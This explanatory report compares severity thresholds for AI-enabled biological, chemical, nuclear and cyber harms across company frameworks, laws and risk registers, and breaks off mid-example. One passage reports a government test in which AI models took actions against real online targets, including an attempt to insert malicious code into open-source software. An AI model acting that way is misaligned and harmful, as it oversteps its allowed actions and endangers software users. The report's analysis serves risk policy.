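# A Common Severity Scale for Biological, Chemical, Nuclear and Cyber Risks from AI

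## What severity means and what is being compared

A severity scale ranks harmful events by how bad they are. A common severity scale ranks different kinds of events together, so that people can judge whether an epidemic is worse than a power grid failure, and by how much. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical question because the same general-purpose models can help with several kinds of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write malicious code and models that give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons. AI companies, legislators and government risk agencies have to decide which of these dangers need stronger safeguards and which need more money and staff. They compare the dangers using counts of deaths, sums of money or numbered levels.

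If a disease outbreak kills 2,000 people and costs $1 billion, and a cyberattack kills 20 people and costs $30 billion, the outbreak is a hundred times larger by deaths and the cyberattack is thirty times larger by cost. Which is worse depends partly on how much money should weigh as much as one death, so more facts about the two events would help only up to a point.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

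Severity is how bad an event is if it happens. Likelihood is how probable the event is, or how often it happens, over a stated period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the two. The figures for the outbreak and the cyberattack are severities, so they don't indicate how likely either event is to happen this century.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a path from hazard to harm for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Severity describes the consequence rather than the hazard, since the same model may only ever be used to help medical researchers.

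Expected harm folds severity and likelihood into one number. For each possible event, multiply its probability or yearly frequency by its severity, then add up the results. Suppose one kind of accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill 100,000. Each comes to ten expected deaths a year, although the second accident is a hundred times as severe. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the sum for a single route of attack as

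E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. With 200 attempts, a 1% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, expected harm is $100 million a year. Only h is severity.

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, compared with the tools otherwise available. Researchers measure it by giving some people access to a model and others, say, only the internet, and comparing how well the two groups do a task. Uplift can raise N, because more people try, or P, because more of them succeed, without changing h. In the main cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, AI adds attacks and on some routes raises the success rate, but the damage from each successful attack does not change. A finding of large uplift therefore does not show that the harm is severe, and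 AI contributes little to some very severe events.

AI policy uses two kinds of threshold that are easily confused. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A severity threshold is an amount of harm above which an event counts as severe or catastrophic under a policy or law. OpenAI sets its own at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers can check a model against a capability threshold before anyone is harmed, but they can't test it against a severity threshold, which describes the kind of event the safeguards are meant to prevent.

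Koessler and colleagues propose connecting the two with a risk threshold, which limits likelihood and severity together. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds and use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds. They advise against basing decisions on risk thresholds alone yet, because estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable.

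### Four kinds of harm

The CBRN domains need separate descriptions, though policy documents often treat them as a single category. Chin describes the whole class as having a direct causal path and consequences mostly confined to those involved in the activity. That description suits a chemical release in a building much better than an epidemic, which reaches people on other continents who had nothing to do with its origin.

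Biological attacks harm people, or else crops and livestock, in which case the loss is mainly economic. According to a National Academies fact sheet (2004), prepared with the US Department of Homeland Security, a biological attack may go unnoticed for hours, days or even weeks, unlike a chemical or nuclear attack. Health workers will probably be the first to notice, when they see an unusual pattern of illness. By then, a contagious disease will have been spreading, and infected travellers may have carried it a long way. Finding the attacker is typically much harder than after a conventional terrorist attack. Fear of infection also adds to the load on hospitals. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, but thousands who thought they were infected sought treatment. Recovery is slow, and the UK Government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*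 (2026), expects a pandemic to burden health and social care for several years.

A chemical release injures people who breathe in or touch the substance, often within minutes, and it is usually clear that something has happened. Poison does not multiply, so people who were never near it are mostly safe. Survivors can have lasting injuries, and a contaminated site may stay shut until crews have cleaned it. Chemical events vary too much in size for the whole category to have one place on a severity scale. The cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked crowded trains in Tokyo with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, whereas the nerve-agent poisoning in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 harmed a handful of people. ITPro reported in *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* that the UK's 2023 risk register rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as more severe than small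 CBRN attacks like the one in Salisbury.

Nuclear and radiological weapons both expose people to radiation, but they cause different kinds of harm. A nuclear detonation kills by blast, heat and radiation, often immediately, and destroys a city's buildings. A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill far fewer people, and most of the damage would come from evacuation, contaminated land and fear of radiation that people can't see or smell. Contamination from either can last for years. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and that a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise and fissile material that is hard to get. Those barriers affect the likelihood of a detonation but don't reduce its severity.

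A cyberattack harms people through the computers it disrupts. The direct loss may be stolen money, locked files or a copied database, and any deaths occur because a hospital or a water plant depended on the damaged machines. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, reported that some of the cyber-related scenarios new to the UK's 2026 register could in theory cause mass casualties. How quickly the effects become apparent varies enormously. Thieves can copy data for months before anyone notices, while a national power outage, whatever its cause, is obvious immediately. The UK Government expects consumers without backup generators to lose power instantly, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications to fail rapidly after that.

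The total cost of cyberattacks is hard to estimate even afterwards. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The gap is partly because the FBI receives reports mainly from Americans, and partly because the larger figure includes spending on defence. Engineers can usually restore or replace damaged systems, but the theft of secrets and the deaths of patients during outages are irreversible.

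### Deaths, money and tiers

Counting deaths is the simplest way to compare these domains, because a death means the same thing in each and readers understand the number without explanation. By this measure, though, a cyberattack that bankrupts thousands of firms but kills nobody has a severity of zero.

Measuring harm in money counts those losses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, plots twelve scenarios on one severity axis from 0 to 100, with economic impact as the proxy for harm. Its categories include cybersecurity incidents, disruption of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics and human extinction. An analyst who measures harm in money must either put a price on lives or leave out most of what is bad about losing them. The study also mentions a health-based measure that scores each affected person from 0 to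 1 by how much the event affected their health.

The remaining method is to use severity tiers, a few ordered levels that each have their own bands of deaths, cost or other effects. The UK register has five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and bases each rating on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Tiers implicitly put a price on lives when they place deaths and financial losses at the same level. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-level scale whose top level was, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They concede that the anchors at a given level might not be equivalent.

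How much arithmetic a scale will bear depends on its type.

- An ordinal scale gives order only. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: the runner in second place beat the runner in third, perhaps by a second and perhaps by ten minutes.
- An interval scale has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. In degrees Celsius the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
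- A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples mean something. Ten kilograms of flour is twice as much as five.

Deaths and dollars are ratio scales, but severity tiers are ordinal, and their steps can be very uneven. In the rubric that Saeri and colleagues used, the "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties and the "severe" level goes up to 1 million deaths, so one severe event can kill thousands of times as many people as another. Level 4 on such a scale can't be read as twice as bad as level 2. Saeri and colleagues report a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 for dangerous AI capabilities, but averaging the ratings treats these uneven steps as equal.

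Even on a ratio scale such as a death count, 2,000 deaths is 100 times as many as 20, but whether it is 100 times as bad is a value judgement.

### Setting thresholds and setting priorities

People compare severities for two purposes, which need different things from the scale. The first is to set a threshold above which safeguards are required. For this, the scale only has to rank events by severity, because the safeguards are required whether an event is just above the threshold or far above it. But the threshold must mark the same amount of harm in every domain.

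Dividing a budget between biosecurity and cyberdefence is harder. A ranking that puts one above the other doesn't show whether to spend twice as much on it or fifty times. Knowing severity isn't enough either, even on a ratio scale, because likelihood also matters. Saeri and colleagues cite the advice in ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to put in effort in proportion to expected harm. This still leaves out how much harm each extra dollar would prevent.

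In practice, severity alone often determines priorities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends organising AI risks by scope and severity to prioritise limited resources. OpenAI puts biological evaluations ahead of chemical ones because biological threats have the higher potential severity. Koessler and colleagues give a more careful argument for linking severity to priorities. If a company states its risk thresholds for cyber and CBRN in one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, it can set them at the same level and so allocate safety resources consistently across the two. Thresholds that describe only capabilities may unintentionally correspond to quite different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues grant, though, that a company could get the same benefit from the risk estimates alone, without thresholds.

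A scale that covers every kind of event is common only if equal positions on it mean equal harm, whichever domain the event comes from. The formula N × P × h does not guarantee this alone, because Anterola and colleagues measure h in a unit specific to each domain. A biological total in deaths and a cyber total in dollars can both be correct, but they cannot be added. The scale must also keep severity separate from likelihood and support the comparisons its users need to make. Setting a threshold requires ranking events by severity, while setting a budget also requires knowing how many times worse one event is than another. The UK register applies one standard method to all its acute risks and plots likelihood on a separate axis. A pandemic and a national power outage both score 5, catastrophic. The worst of seven dimensions drives each score, so the two events may score 5 because of quite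 different kinds of harm, and the score does not show whether one is ten times worse than the other.

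## Thresholds of deaths or dollars in company frameworks and AI laws

Most AI developers and legislators set a single severity threshold, and few grade harms on a multi-level scale like the UK register's. When they give figures, an event usually meets the threshold by causing either a certain number of casualties or a certain dollar value of damage. The figures vary widely. OpenAI alone uses two thresholds, and the higher is at least forty times the lower.

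### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the higher threshold, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

Passing this bar is only one of five conditions for a place on the framework's main list, which currently holds biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. There must also be a plausible route from the AI capability to the harm, and a way to test for the capability. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. A nuclear detonation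 would easily kill thousands, yet OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological capabilities on a secondary list, for areas that do not meet all five conditions.

The lower threshold is in OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, which covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework, which in places goes beyond the law, as its own account of how it manages the most serious risks. It also wants to be free to revise that account as the science develops, and to define catastrophic risk differently from legislators.

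OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower severity threshold than its older Preparedness Framework, 50 deaths rather than thousands, but its capability thresholds are no stricter. Its middle CBRN tier repeats, nearly word for word, the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold of meaningful help to a novice. Its top cyber tier likewise repeats the older framework's "Critical" threshold.

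This may be reasonable, since a model that helps a novice make a pathogen could contribute to 60 deaths or to 60,000, and the same warning sign can apply to both. But it suggests that the figures had little influence on where OpenAI set its capability thresholds. Decisions before release depend on capability anyway. OpenAI, for example, was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The figures matter more after an incident, when a company has to work out whether the law requires it to report.

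### Companies that give no figure

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also on the list, define severe harm without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "significant" harm from "severe" harm. Its lower CBRN capability level covers models that create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm, and its higher level covers models that add "expected harm at severe scale". At either level, a release requires staff to assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place. At the higher level, it also requires a safety case, an assessable argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

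Google DeepMind gives no number for "significant" or "severe", even in its glossary, so an outsider can't tell which word would apply to a chemical attack that kills 200 people. Cyber risk has only the higher level, so there is no category for a model that makes moderately harmful cyberattacks more likely, though the company may add one.

The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous too, because expected harm already includes likelihood. Suppose "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths. A model that raises the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by one percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. So does a model that leads to a hundred extra attacks a year with ten deaths each. Both models qualify if the threshold applies to total expected deaths, but only the first qualifies if it applies to each event.

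Companies have some reason to leave the numbers out. Nobody can forecast the death toll of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of two, and if the threshold were 1,000 deaths, staff might argue that the likely toll was 900. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. But without numbers, people outside a company can't check whether it applied words like "severe" consistently, or whether "severe" means the same amount of harm in biology as in cyber.

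Anthropic sets the highest bar of the three. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. Its nearest equivalent to a unit of measurement is COVID-19. One of its capability thresholds covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons whose consequences could be comparable to the pandemic's or worse. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had set a higher bar for the same threat, describing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

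COVID-19 is an imprecise benchmark. The pandemic killed millions of people, shut schools and cost trillions of dollars, and the policy doesn't specify which of these a comparable event has to match. A chemical weapon also seems unlikely to match the death toll, because poison doesn't spread from person to person, so the threshold will mostly apply to biological weapons even though it names chemical ones too.

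### How cyber left Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It had no formal one before 2026 either, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. The policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment". Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that reference and the radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

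Anthropic's published criteria for choosing threats fit that guess. In its February report, Anthropic prioritises threats that are both highly likely and potentially very damaging. It gives less priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Cyberattacks have been frequent, but none has come close to destabilising the world, and a billion-dollar attack is too small to count if the bar is a global catastrophe.

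Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August 2026, again assessed four threats: misalignment, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. Yet cyber drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the cybersecurity blog rud.is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had run one challenge 122 times with internet access and without the models' normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets online. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into open-source software. Mainly because of these results, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

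Anthropic had also kept Mythos 5 from general release because tests showed a large advance in offensive cyber ability. So it restricts models over cyber capabilities even though its main safety policy has no threshold for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called the omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thought in practice Anthropic needed to deal with them.

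Anthropic does cover cyber offence in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law and which sets out tiers for both cyber offence and CBRN threats. Like OpenAI, it has one document for its own priorities and another for those of legislators. A policy limited to existential threats can leave out cyber entirely, while one with a $1 billion threshold covers it alongside biological weapons.

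### What the laws count

California's first attempt at a law for the most capable models, SB 1047, used different measures for different domains. To qualify, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon had to cause "mass casualties", a term the bill did not define. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure could qualify by causing either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A released crop disease that ruined farmers but harmed nobody's health could have qualified only under a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

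Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and applies one pair of figures to every domain. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things:

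- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Crossing the threshold has modest consequences. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures, but requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The advocacy group ARI criticizes the bill for this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that transparency alone is not enough.

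The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The amended act follows California in using thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and in requiring the harm to come from a single incident. It now covers a chemical attack with 70 victims, but not a long run of separate cyberattacks that reaches $1 billion of damage only in total.

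The European Union gives no figures for its equivalent, systemic risk. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, names four such risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories define their own risk tiers. The Code's only numbers are deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. These deadlines don't rank incidents by severity, because an outage may need a faster response than a death that has already happened. One death is enough to trigger a report, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 51.

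In a June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) also asked governments to make testing for catastrophic risks mandatory for developers and to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

| Text | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not required |
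| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | Required |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | No figure ("significant" and "severe") | No figure | Not required |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No figure; COVID-19 as benchmark for novel weapons | No figure | Not required |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | Required |
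| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | Required |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million, but not for CBRN weapons | Not required; a series of cyberattacks could count |
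| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No figure | No figure | Not required |

The pairs of figures also imply an exchange rate between lives and money, which differs from one text to another.

### One incident or many

Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack hospitals and small firms throughout a year. They succeed 30 times, and each successful attack costs the victims $50 million. The total is $1.5 billion, which would cross the threshold if one attack had caused it, but under a single-incident rule none of the 30 attacks comes near.

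The rule makes it easier to count the harm from an epidemic together. One release of a pathogen might infect people in 40 countries over two years, and it would be natural to call it one incident because all the infections trace back to one act. The 30 cyberattacks have no such common origin, even if the same model helped with all of them. If the criminals got in through the same flaw in the same software, though, a lawyer could argue for one incident or for 30, and the answer would determine whether the $1.5 billion in losses counts as a single total. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using the phrase "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

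The rule makes sense because almost any widely used product contributes to 50 deaths given enough time, and a definition without such a limit would eventually cover them all. It is also easier to establish what a model contributed to one attack than to a year of attacks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the opposite gap. One danger OpenAI associates with High cyber capability is a large increase in the volume of existing attacks. Losses from these attacks could in principle add up to hundreds of billions of dollars, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't limited to single incidents. But the definition has no time limit either. If AI added $20 billion a year to the world's cyber losses, the total would reach $200 billion after ten years. Whether that is severe harm depends on the period over which losses are counted, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

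### How much the model has to contribute

Suppose a trained biologist is preparing an attack, gets stuck, and solves the problem with a model's help. Solving it without the model would have taken another month. The attack kills 80 people.

Under SB 53, the model may have materially contributed, since it gave expert-level assistance and the death toll is over 50. The law doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as "material", though it excludes information that was publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. OpenAI's "net new" condition is stricter. It isn't met if this biologist could have mounted the same attack at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's baseline in its threshold for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of, for instance, 2023. How much harm people attribute to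 a model therefore depends on the baseline as well as the model.

Companies can also judge the risk their models add by comparing them with competitors' models. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, its own release probably adds little risk. Several companies could reason this way about the same attack, and each could be right that its own release adds little.

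California's definition covers a biological attack that a person commits with expert-level help from a model, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A human-led cyberattack on a power grid could therefore cause $10 billion of damage and still fall outside the cyberattack clause, even with expert-level help from a model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a broader category of cyber risk, which includes lowering the barriers for malicious human attackers.

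### Injuries and lost income

The sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed fewer than 20 people and injured many more. It would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths but might meet a threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured, depending on how doctors classified the survivors. Chemical attacks often injure far more people than they kill, so whether a threshold counts injuries matters more for them than for most other events. The short version of California's threshold omits injuries. The California State Assembly analysis refers to "more than 50 deaths", and OpenAI's legal framework counts only fatalities, although it does not present its list of risks as complete.

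Thresholds that include injuries give them the same weight as deaths. Under SB 53, an attack that leaves 60 people with serious but treatable burns counts the same as one that kills 60. OpenAI's term "grave injury" may require more severe harm than "serious injury", but OpenAI doesn't define the term.

The money clause in SB 53 raises a similar problem, because it covers only damage to or loss of property. Suppose a cyberattack stops card payments in a large country for three days. Nobody steals anything and no equipment breaks, but shops and their suppliers lose $5 billion in sales. A court might decide that the lost sales were not property, even though most people would call the attack a billion-dollar disaster. Stolen money or a destroyed turbine would count. Encrypted files are harder to classify, because the owner still has them but can't use them.

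The lost sales would count as "economic damage" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but $5 billion is far below its threshold of hundreds of billions. The Frontier Governance Framework counts "property damages or losses", so the payment failure qualifies only if "losses" is not limited to property. A narrow reading would exclude fewer epidemics. They also cost far more in lost income than in damaged property, but a large one passes the threshold on deaths alone.

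An event can also fall just short of both the death and dollar thresholds. A cyberattack that kills 45 people and causes $900 million of property damage is below both figures in California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and each of OpenAI's frameworks, and none of these texts adds the two kinds of harm together. Yet an attack that kills 51 people and damages no property exceeds SB 53's death threshold.

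## Severity tiers in national risk assessments and expert surveys

An analyst compiling a national risk register would still grade the cyberattack with 45 deaths and $900 million of property damage. The analyst rates each kind of harm separately, usually from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings into one level. This attack is at level 3, "moderate", on the UK's scale for both deaths and cost.

The designers of such a scale have to choose which harms to count, where each level begins and how to combine the results. Changing only the rule for combining results can move an event by three levels.

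### Combining several harms into one level

Suppose a cyberattack stops card payments and fuel deliveries across a country for ten days. Thirty people die, mostly because ambulances and carers can't reach them, and the economy loses £12 billion. The attack would be level 2 for deaths and level 5 for cost on the UK's bands. Suppose analysts also rate it 4 for disruption to essential services and 1 for environmental damage.

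| Rule | Calculation | Overall level |
|---|---|---|
| Worst dimension | Highest of 2, 5, 4 and 1 | 5 |
| Average | (2 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, with 70% of the weight on deaths and 10% on each other harm | 1.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.4 | 2 |

If the analysts put the 70% on cost instead, the weighted sum is 4.2 and the attack moves up to level 4.

The worst-dimension rule prevents mild scores on other dimensions from hiding a terrible one, but it gives this attack the same 5 as an event that scores 5 on every dimension. An average can obscure a severe score, and it also depends on how many dimensions the designers happened to include. Adding three dimensions on which the attack scores 0 would lower its average to 1.7. A weighted sum at least makes the value judgement visible, though somebody has to choose and defend the weights.

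### The UK National Risk Register

British officials score each of the register's seven dimensions from 0 to 5. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) says they then combine the scores but doesn't explain how. The UK Government says the most severe consequences drive the rating, which is close to a worst-dimension rule, but it doesn't explicitly state one.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists the bands for deaths and cost, and Infosecurity Magazine reports matching figures for level 3 in the 2026 edition.

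| Level | Deaths | Cost | Examples in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | – |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | Smaller-scale CBRN attacks |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | Cyberattacks on infrastructure |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | Medium-scale CBRN attacks; outbreak of an emerging disease |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | Pandemic; larger-scale CBRN attacks; national power outage |

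Deaths rise about fivefold from one level to the next and costs tenfold, so the implied exchange rate between them changes along the scale.

The top level, level 5, has no upper limit. In the 2025 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, causing as many as 840,000 deaths, over 800 times the minimum for level 5. If the fivefold steps continued upwards, the pandemic would be at level 9. The scale can separate a rail crash from a major flood, but it makes almost no distinctions among events of the sizes that concern AI companies. OpenAI's higher threshold of thousands of deaths and Anthropic's COVID-19 benchmark both fall in level 5.

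CBRN attacks appear at several levels because the government divides them by scale. In the register's 2025 matrix, medium-scale CBRN attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure were both moderate, each with a 5–25% chance of happening. Medium-scale CBRN attacks are one level higher in the 2026 matrix. Cyberattacks on infrastructure are still moderate, and so are the new scenarios for attacks on data centres, a water company and police systems.

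The "moderate" score for infrastructure cyberattacks is an average. To protect sensitive information, the government groups some malicious risks and plots the mean of their scores. The Record noted that in the 2023 edition, an attack that shut down the national electricity transmission system could be catastrophic but was part of a group that scored only moderate. An accidental failure of the same system, which would be just as dangerous for someone on a home ventilator, has its own entry and scores 5.

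A risk's score can also change when the hazard has not. The UK Government put the failure of water infrastructure at level 1 in its 2025 matrix. In 2026 it raised the score to level 5, the same as a pandemic, because further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. A new scenario, a cyberattack on water infrastructure, is at level 3, presumably because it involves only one company, although recovery could take months.

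Each score describes one scenario, which officials call the reasonable worst case. It should be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Severity therefore depends partly on how extreme a scenario officials choose. A pandemic that killed 10% of the people who fell ill would be four times as deadly as the one in the register, and presumably less likely, but an official could defend either as plausible.

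Scoring scenarios separately also misses combinations. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticised British plans for addressing one emergency at a time rather than several that coincide or trigger each other. A cyberattack on hospitals during an epidemic could be much worse than the same attack at another time.

### American and Dutch alternatives

The US Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 estimated six kinds of consequence separately: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, people displaced, psychological distress, and environmental damage. It did not combine them into an overall severity score. This avoids an arbitrary combining rule, but leaves readers to decide whether an event with more deaths is worse than one with more economic damage.

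The assessment also set a low threshold for cyberattacks. An attack on physical infrastructure qualified if it caused a single death or $100 million in losses, whereas the pandemic scenario was a severe influenza outbreak in which a quarter of the population fell ill. *Consolidated unclassified documentation by chapter (in progress)*, an online index of the assessment's papers, labels the public CBRN description "no numbers", so outsiders can't compare the CBRN results with those for cyberattacks or pandemics.

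Dutch analysts graded each scenario from A to E on criteria including deaths, costs and disruption of daily life, and combined the grades in a weighted sum. They then repeated the sum with different weights to see whether the ranking changed. Their highest level for deaths started at 10,000, ten times the British figure, so a disaster with 2,000 deaths would reach the top level on the British scale but not on the Dutch one. Different thresholds are reasonable for national planning, but they make it harder to build a common scale.

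### A survey of AI experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues covered 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each level between late 2025 and late 2030. They rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

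One of the 24 is "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. The panel gave it a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments continue their existing practices, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 27.5%. The estimate is 12% if they adopt pragmatic, cost-effective measures. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns, this category came first, though only 27% of experts picked it.

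These results can't show whether biological or cyber risk is more severe, because the category contains both. Either 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic, which treats $100,000 in losses as equivalent to one death. The 21% might mostly reflect either an expensive cyberattack with few deaths or an engineered pandemic. An expert who added up five years of AI-assisted cybercrime would reach $100 billion far more easily than one who pictured a single attack.

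Saeri and colleagues give "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of an anchor that might not be equivalent to others at the same level. It is also at the catastrophic level but might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than 1 million. Experts may also have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. There is also a gap between the financial bands. "Severe" covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a $30 billion cyberattack fits neither.

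The answers depend heavily on how the top level is defined. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. One tournament defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Surveys of this kind also reflect what respondents are currently thinking about. The United Nations asked 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries about 28 global risks for its *Global Risk Report*. Six years after COVID-19, the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more than that of any other risk, though pandemics are unlikely to have become less severe in that time.

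### Why averages of tiers mislead

Three risks in the Delphi study tie for the highest mean severity, at 3.49: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics (races between developers or states). Despite the equal means, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for competitive dynamics.

The problem is worse when each level covers harms ten times as large as the one below. Take a scale on which level 1 means 10 deaths, level 2 means 100, and so on up to level 5, which means 100,000. Compare two threats:

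- Threat A has an even chance of being level 1 or level 5. Its average level is 3, and its expected death toll is (10 + 100,000) / 2, or about 50,000.
- Threat B is certain to be level 4. Its average level is 4, and its death toll is 10,000.

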